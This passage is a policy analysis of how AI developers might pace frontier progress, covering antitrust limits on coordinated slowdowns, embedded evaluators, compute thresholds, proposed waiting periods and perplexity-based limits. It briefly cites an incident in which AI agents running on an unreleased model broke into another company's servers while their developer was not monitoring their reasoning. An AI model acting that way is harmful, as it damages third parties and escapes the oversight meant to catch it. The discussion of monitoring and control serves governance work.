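Amodei argues that the race to the top works best for the leader, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Zvi takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy. If a company in second place can still set a good example, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward to do so.

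Anthropic can reply that if it fell behind, less careful companies would lead. That is a good reason to stay in front only if Anthropic's extra care reduces the danger more than its extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect well.

METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. This acceleration is uncomfortably close to the "highly capable" threshold in version 3.0, although METR's comparison is with the previous year and covers only well-specified tasks.

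If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, a gain of 52 weeks of progress at the old pace. A complete six-week stop would have removed 12 of those weeks, or 23% of the gain. Across METR's range of estimates, the share lost ranges from about 17% to 50%, so Anthropic would still have made more progress over the year than it did at its old pace.

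### Investors and the November flotation

Staying at the frontier also takes a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, in what WPXI describes as the largest initial public offering on record. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Профиль, so each 1% fall from the offer price would cost shareholders about $15 billion. Investors with that much to lose could make a long pause very hard to sustain.

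Tech Trenches suggests the opposite problem, that warnings about AI help to sell the company. It points out that in 2026 Anthropic's announcements about danger repeatedly came around the time of product launches or financial events, and that the delay was described as a risk to investors before the flotation and as safety leadership afterwards. The author admits having no proof that anyone timed the announcements.

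The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, is a poor guide to what investors thought the delay would cost. The shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The shares had already risen about 24% between their low of $73.85 on 25 November and the close before the essay, and investors had been able to read about the delay since October.

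Anthropic chose the delay before it listed, when it had strong reason to please investors, and it warned them that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This suggests that the planned listing did not rule out a six-week delay. However, the company released two models ten days before the listing. Delaying pretraining reduces sales only months later, when the next model would have been ready, so shareholders had not yet felt the effect in early December.

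## When competitors try to slow down together

If all developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. But under American law, agreements among competitors to produce less or to improve their products more slowly are suspect, even when the competitors have good reasons.

### The three-step plan and who backed it

In his September essay, Amodei set out a three-step plan. Each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with much the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

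A company can bring in evaluators on its own, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Slowing the American race would require coordination between developers, which raises legal problems. For example, the law firm Holland & Knight suggests developers might agree that any model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass alignment tests before it is released or developed further. Developers could also agree to limit the compute they use, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or the use of AI to improve AI.

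Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed "variations" of the plan within hours. The variations were large. Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would not be pacing in Amodei's sense, because a developer could still use the unreleased model to build its successor.

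The only concrete promise a rival made was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's speed. Anthropic itself said it would keep training and releasing frontier models while the evaluators worked, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the responsibility on each company separately. In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he says a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it. Zuckerberg, who had delayed one of Meta's models, also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. This view has some merit, because a company that sells unsafe products can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits, so it already has a reason to fix them.

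However, this reasoning works best for faults that hurt a company's own customers after release. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and they broke into another company's servers. A policy of releasing only safe products would not have stopped them. Huang also has a commercial interest in the answer, as Amodei does, because he sells the chips that developers race to buy.

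### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, so the companies can't defend them by showing good effects. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

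An agreement on pace could count as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight warns that if a court saw it as a bare promise to produce less, a safety justification would probably not save it. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" is far riskier than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Developers would therefore try to show that any limit on pace was a necessary part of a wider safety project, hoping the court would apply the rule of reason.

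Even that might not be enough, because the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. But under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, so defendants can't justify one by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for coordination is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. Developers would have to claim that coordination benefits competition, perhaps because customers buy more AI when they trust it.

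This legal risk can turn the developers' assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each developer, racing alone 3 and mutual racing 2. If developers who agree to restrain themselves each expect to lose 1.5 points to lawsuits, mutual restraint is worth only 2.5, and each does better by racing while the other holds back. Developers that slow down independently avoid the lawsuits, but they lack the promises that would let them count on each other.

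### What rivals may share

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, they thought companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as how to recognise and defend against an attack, if the sharing was properly designed. The agencies distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans.

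AI developers could presumably exchange reports of dangerous model behaviour on the same basis. Release dates and training spending are different, because companies compete on them. The table shows roughly how the legal risk changes with what developers do together.

| What developers do together | Whether it slows the race | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents, flaws and attacks | Not directly | Low |
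| Run a joint safety research project | Not directly | Low |
| Agree on tests a model must pass before further development | When a model fails | Uncertain |
| Agree on limits to training compute or on release dates | Yes | High |
| Ask the government to set a limit | Only if it does | Very low |

Among private agreements, then, the legal risk rises with the amount of time that the agreement could buy.

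The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does little to change this. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to encourage companies to do research together. The Act requires courts to judge genuine joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins an antitrust suit against them can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages.

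The Act would suit a joint laboratory where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google studied deception in models. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information they have shared. It would therefore generally exclude a promise by each company to do less capability research of its own. Congress extended the Act in 2004 to bodies that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them, so developers that agreed on common tests through a standards body would still have to defend their own conduct.

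### The car makers' emissions cartel

A European case shows how a regulator can distinguish legal from illegal agreements between competitors when the agreement is about technology. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the liquid or go longer between refills.

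From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (which includes Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about systems that use AdBlue to clean exhaust. The European Commission concluded in July 2021 that they had agreed on AdBlue tank sizes, how far cars could travel between refills, and expected AdBlue consumption. All of them had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but each now knew that its rivals would not try to outdo it.

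The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone, without price fixing, as a cartel. The Commission also told the companies that parts of their cooperation were acceptable, namely standardising the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank, discussing quality standards for AdBlue and developing dosing software together.

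AI developers would have a better justification than the car makers, who held back a cleaner product and left the public breathing dirtier air. The developers would be holding back more capable products to protect the public, and they would be doing it openly. But in both cases, rivals decide among themselves how far a technology will advance, and their customers have no say.

The case also shows a risk of common safety standards. European law set a minimum, and the car makers agreed not to go much beyond it. If AI developers agreed on one set of safety tests, each might stop trying to be safer than the others, which would weaken Amodei's race to the top. A sensible agreement would therefore let every company exceed the standard and advertise that it had.

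### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for triple damages and an injunction, and that they don't accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

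The plaintiffs' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the decision not to wait proves intent.

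This evidence is weaker than it looks, because section 1 requires an agreement and these executives may only have shared an opinion. The statements Stan describes don't include a date, a limit on compute or a capability at which anyone must stop. Google's run of releases that autumn, described in the previous section, is hard to reconcile with a pact to slow down. Lehane's statement is the most useful to the plaintiffs, but its importance depends on what the companies discussed in those weeks. If they exchanged reports of misbehaving agents, they probably acted legally. Discussing training schedules would have been much riskier legally.

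The damages might also be modest. If, hypothetically, slower progress took 5% off the value of a $20 monthly subscription for ten million people, each would lose $1 a month, and together they would lose $120 million in a year. Tripled, the damages would be $360 million, which companies that raise tens of billions could afford. An injunction would probably matter more, since it could stop the companies from coordinating at all.

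The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and didn't settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

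Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This fits American law, which generally allows competitors to lobby together even for rules that would restrict competition.

In November, four non-profit organisations sued Meta and the companies accused in the other suit of slowing down together. They asked a California state court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups rely on the state's law against unfair competition.

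### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The industry's request seems to have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more accommodating. He thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

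Such a meeting could lead to a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a company's proposed conduct. As Mondaq explains, such guidance binds only the agency's own enforcement decisions. Private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the guidance persuasive. An agency can't create an exemption that Congress has not enacted, so the government waiver Amodei wants would not necessarily have prevented the Buist suit.

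Some former officials who usually favour strong enforcement oppose an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. He is probably right about incident reports and joint research. His argument is less helpful on the pace of development, because a careful company may fall behind a careless one.

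The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about developers coordinating the pace of AI development. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One said that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that new technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency can easily withdraw its guidance. A third preferred regulation in advance, saying the major developers had shown that they couldn't be relied on to put safety first. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes the experts anonymously and doesn't say how many took each side.

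The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that agency guidance can't give companies legal certainty where they most need it. One expert objected that weighing safety against lost competition may conflict with National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) and is beyond the agencies' expertise. If so, a favorable letter from the agencies about an agreement on the pace of development would rest on doubtful law, and cautious companies might still refuse to sign the agreement.

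But the companies need an exemption only if they set the limit themselves. If a law set it, they would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with one another. Amodei calls regulation that covers all American frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", because it also binds those that would not volunteer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

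The accord has three layers of oversight for each company: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Public companies oversee their financial reporting in a similar way, but in the United States the law backs up that oversight, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A company that ignores the accord faces no comparable penalty. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

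The accord also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes, which is why Gan finds that it could lower the risk without slowing anyone. Meta and Nvidia both signed, although Zuckerberg and Huang had just argued against a joint slowdown. They could accept audits without giving up their position on speed.

This omission probably keeps the signatories out of trouble with antitrust law, since they have not promised to produce less. If they had, the president's signature would not have protected them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

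The accord applies to companies, one of the three levels at which a rule can bind, but it doesn't govern the race. It could still be useful, since a board committee that had seen the alerts of June 2026 might have asked why OpenAI was restarting its tests. But the accord relies on companies choosing to act on what their auditors find, and acting takes time that their rivals can use.

### How embedded evaluators work

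An embedded evaluator works inside a company while it is still training a model, whereas an ordinary outside evaluator tests the finished model for a few days or weeks and writes a report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators will be able to watch a model develop, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. They can then report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

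Evaluators working inside AI companies could fill the largest gap in any pacing agreement, which is verification. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. Someone inside can check what the chips are doing. If OpenAI promised to suspend a training run, an evaluator could confirm that it had stopped and that engineers had not restarted it under another name.

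Amodei uses bank supervision as his model. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal records, question managers and look for risks that could make the bank fail. The law requires a bank to show examiners its books, and regulators can order it to change its behaviour. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer have no such legal powers, and the developer decides how much they see.

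Even legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. OpenAI's staff also saw warning signs before the July attack, so an evaluator who can only report problems may not be enough.

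In practice, AI developers have given outsiders less access than employees get, as METR found at Anthropic. Zvi says that protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and annoying even for a developer with no misconduct to hide. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that outsiders will get the least access where the commercial stakes are highest, including to the training methods they would need to see to judge a company's pace.

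Anthropic admits that nobody has set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly until pooled or government money is available. Anthropic has also discussed a trial with METR, which METR would pay for itself.

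On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators to have no one from frontier companies as owners or governors, no other significant business with those companies, and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it could find the second condition difficult to meet. Some critics doubt that METR is independent either, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work.

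Evaluators could create an antitrust problem of their own. Accenture plans to work with several developers. If it told each developer when the others had scheduled their next training runs, it would be passing on commercial information that rivals should not share. It could avoid this by reporting to the government, or by publishing only whether each company had kept its public commitments. Rivals would then learn whether a promised pause was real without seeing each other's plans.

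### Self-policing, cartels and the cost of waiting

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, argues against all this. It says that large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers, so the rules would strangle newcomers and protect companies like Anthropic. The economist George Stigler argued more generally, half a century ago, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trump made much the same point by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

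The worry about costs is reasonable. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year in evaluation, which is about 0.25% of what it raised when it went public but more than many start-ups could afford. A rule could avoid most of this harm by applying only to developers above a high capability threshold. The rule would still protect the largest companies from competition with one another, because a leader that is allowed to slow down together with its closest rivals no longer has to fear that they will overtake it.

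The terms of an agreement are a better guide to whether it is a cartel than the companies' motives, because in Gan's model a common delay serves the labs' own interests as well as everyone else's safety. An agreement is less likely to be a cartel if it leaves prices alone, ends on a fixed date and lets someone other than the signatories decide when a model is safe enough. The developers have not yet published an agreement that anyone could judge in this way.

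The objection that companies would be policing themselves is harder to answer. The companies would decide which evaluators to admit, what to show them and whether to act on their findings. The car makers' cartel lasted five years and came to light because one member confessed. An AI developer that broke a promise to slow down would have good reason to keep quiet, and its evaluators might not have seen the evidence.

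Supporters of coordination can reply that nobody else is limiting the pace, and that a company that waits alone for the government to act may lose its lead in the meantime. If dangerous capabilities are as close as Amodei fears, even a flawed agreement between the leading developers could be better than none. The companies could also write the agreement to expire once a law took over.

This is a good argument for a temporary agreement with outside checks, but the AI Futures Project estimates that such an agreement could gain only about a year without China. It also would not bind a domestic rival that stayed out. If Google or Meta kept going at full speed, the signatories would be in much the same position as a company that slows down alone.

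## Laws that bind developers, and proposals to limit their speed

A law can bind developers that would never join a voluntary agreement. Its drafters must decide which developers it covers, what those developers must do, and who can stop them. Most laws and bills so far base coverage at least partly on the number of computing operations used to train a model.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

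California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. No research showed that models became dangerous at that threshold. Supporters wanted to cover the generation after GPT-4, and they used training compute as a rough stand-in for capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that compute is a poor stand-in and is getting worse.

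The main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in the month of the veto. It improved on earlier models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning about each question. That reasoning uses compute when the model answers, so a count of training operations does not include it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

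Training compute is also hard to define. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, pretraining used roughly 99% of the total. By mid-2025, observers estimated post-training's share at 10 to 20% and expected it to rise. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and restarts. If a developer uses a large model to find a better design, then trains a second model on that design with little compute, the regulator would also have to decide whether the second model counts. A developer near the threshold would argue for whichever method kept it below.

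A fixed compute threshold can miss highly capable models and cover less capable ones. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. In two years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train using only 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let smaller companies train models above the threshold that were by then far behind the frontier, and officials would spend their time on those.

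Laws could instead regulate models that show dangerous abilities, but researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may also emerge partway through training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for these abilities, since finding one would trigger the law. Williams and Freund saw the same incentive in Anthropic's old promise to pause.

### Duties that follow the company

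Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers instead, through entity-based regulation, in which a company's duties depend on what kind of developer it is. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and a legislator without technical training can understand a budget.

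They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because an approved drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. The Hugging Face incident supports the comparison. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during its tests and misunderstood its own security alerts. These were failures of the company, and a law that covered only the properties of its models could have missed them. Such a law could also miss the theft of an algorithm or an employee's sabotage of safety systems.

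The $1 billion trigger also has weaknesses. A developer that copies other companies' methods might build a dangerous model for much less. DeepSeek, for example, needed only four months to follow o1 with a reasoning model. A company could also reclassify research as product development, or split its spending between related firms unless the law counted them together. Officials can't easily check what a company "plans" to spend. The $1 billion figure will also go out of date as budgets grow, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer it only as an illustration and accept that legislators may need to revise it.

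The proposal for entity-based regulation specifies whom to regulate and deliberately leaves open what the regulated companies should have to do. An entity-based law could require an annual report or ban a training run. It counts as race-level governance only if its duties change how the companies compete.

### What the existing laws require

Developers' obligations under the European Union's AI Act depend primarily on the model, while those under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depend on both the model and the company. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

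| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers above similar compute and revenue thresholds |
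| Main duties | Document every model; for systemic-risk models, also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
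| Power over speed | The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or withdraw it | None | None |

California's revenue test spares small companies, but a start-up that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would also escape most of the state's duties. It would still meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. The EU deals with outdated thresholds by letting the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk.

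None of these laws limits how fast developers can build more capable models. The Commission could keep a model off the European market, but an American developer could still use that model at home to build the next one. New York came closest to such a limit in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

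SB 53 can make a company's promises enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that promised a pause in its framework could be fined for breaking that promise. This gives developers a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he describes the first as written for the law and the second as "for real".

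The fines are also unlikely to deter a company that wants to win a race. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, whereas 3% of its annual revenue is $1.5 billion. The American fines are probably much smaller than the gain from racing.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a stronger law with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so its coverage is entity-based, although several of its duties depend on testing models.

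1. Developers would assess the risks every time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block release and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
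5. If a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safety and security, the law could block its training or use.

The first three give outsiders information and some power to act on it. The fourth and fifth limit speed directly. Parekh believes that no head of a frontier lab had previously proposed a government speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which stops the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He wants a line between the present use of AI in research and full recursive self-improvement.

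### How much time a waiting period buys

The comparison with a control rod is apt, because the wait delays a developer more when the new model is more useful for research. Researchers could keep using the old model, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait. If the new one would make them *g* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets them back *W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Time lost in a 60-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
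|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 54 days | 81 days |

Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait for each generation would delay that AI by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both figures generously assume that no progress happens during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research and work continued with the old one during the wait, the longer waits would gain only six to nine months.

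Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, makes a narrower objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He calls the proposed pace "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports him on the initial wait. But the agency could extend that wait, and the fifth principle could hold up a model indefinitely, so the delay would depend mainly on how readily officials used those powers.

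Two or three months to study each new model would be useful even if the wait barely slowed the race, as long as people knew what to look for.

### Ways round the wait

A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied only to improvements of more than, say, 10% on some measure, ten successive 5% improvements would never trigger it, although together they would amount to about 63%. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

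The law would also have to define when the waiting period starts. Developers often keep training a model after it becomes useful, so a company could declare training finished early and improve the model during the wait. If the law let the company use the model for safety research in the meantime, as Anthropic's voluntary version allows, someone would have to check which projects were really about safety. An embedded evaluator could inspect records of who used the model and for what, but it would be harder to spot a researcher who asked the model for one good idea and passed it off as their own.

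The law would also need a baseline for "significantly greater capabilities". If it compared a model with its developer's previous one, every lab would have to wait and the gaps between them would stay roughly the same. If it compared the model with the best one anywhere, only the leader would have to wait. A leader three months ahead whose new model doubled its research speed would then lose about half its lead in a single 90-day wait.

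The second and fifth principles depend on tests, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can do them well enough. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Zvi similarly can't see how to specify a risk assessment that a determined company couldn't game. He supports independent audits of the assessments, but wants to know who would do the audits and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough.

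These objections weaken the case for a rule that lets developers go ahead after passing a test more than the case for the waiting period, which provides some time even if the tests find nothing. That is a good reason to keep both the rule and the waiting period.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argues that people might not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. In NDTV Profit, Altman says the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but he calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

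OpenAI's second principle, the series of capability thresholds, is more concrete. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki suggests, for example, that developers might first have to find a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a different kind of limit, a maximum yearly rate of growth in capability that developers could agree to. Such a cap would delay any developer that wanted to go faster. The new thresholds wouldn't delay anyone if the safeguards were ready in time, but could hold developers back for years if they weren't. They tie the permitted pace to progress on safety, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a rule should. But they also give everyone a strong interest in deciding that the safeguards are good enough.

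### What perplexity measures

OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To find its perplexity, developers run it over text that it hasn't seen in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

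Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the model's perplexity on the passage is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.16. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity (about 1.15 here), which also falls as predictions improve.

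In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published some of the company's scores. They come mainly from its internal code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose. The third column assumes the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
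| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", so far unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. He expects that AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up with the full acceleration this would allow. Such improvements would let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of operations. A compute threshold wouldn't capture this change, but perplexity should reflect it. Developers already measure perplexity throughout pretraining, so they couldn't easily avoid knowing when they had crossed a limit.

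### Whether perplexity could support a rule

Besides the difficulty of comparing labs and the gains from reasoning that perplexity misses, Pachocki points out that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Text is also never perfectly predictable, so perplexity has an unknown floor that no model can go below.

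It is hard to know where to put a limit without knowing the floor. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if the floor is 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to produce larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that seems cautious could be far too loose.

The way a lab divides text into tokens affects the score. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the first could score 0.80 and the second 1.00. A regulator could correct for this by measuring the error per character. Differences in training data would be harder to correct for, since a model trained on a lot of code will predict code better. Labs also can't check one another's scores on OpenAI's private code.

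The omission of post-training is more serious. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including its first reasoning models. A company could evade the limit by stopping pretraining just short of it and putting its remaining compute into reinforcement learning. OpenAI would use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which this history shows are necessary.

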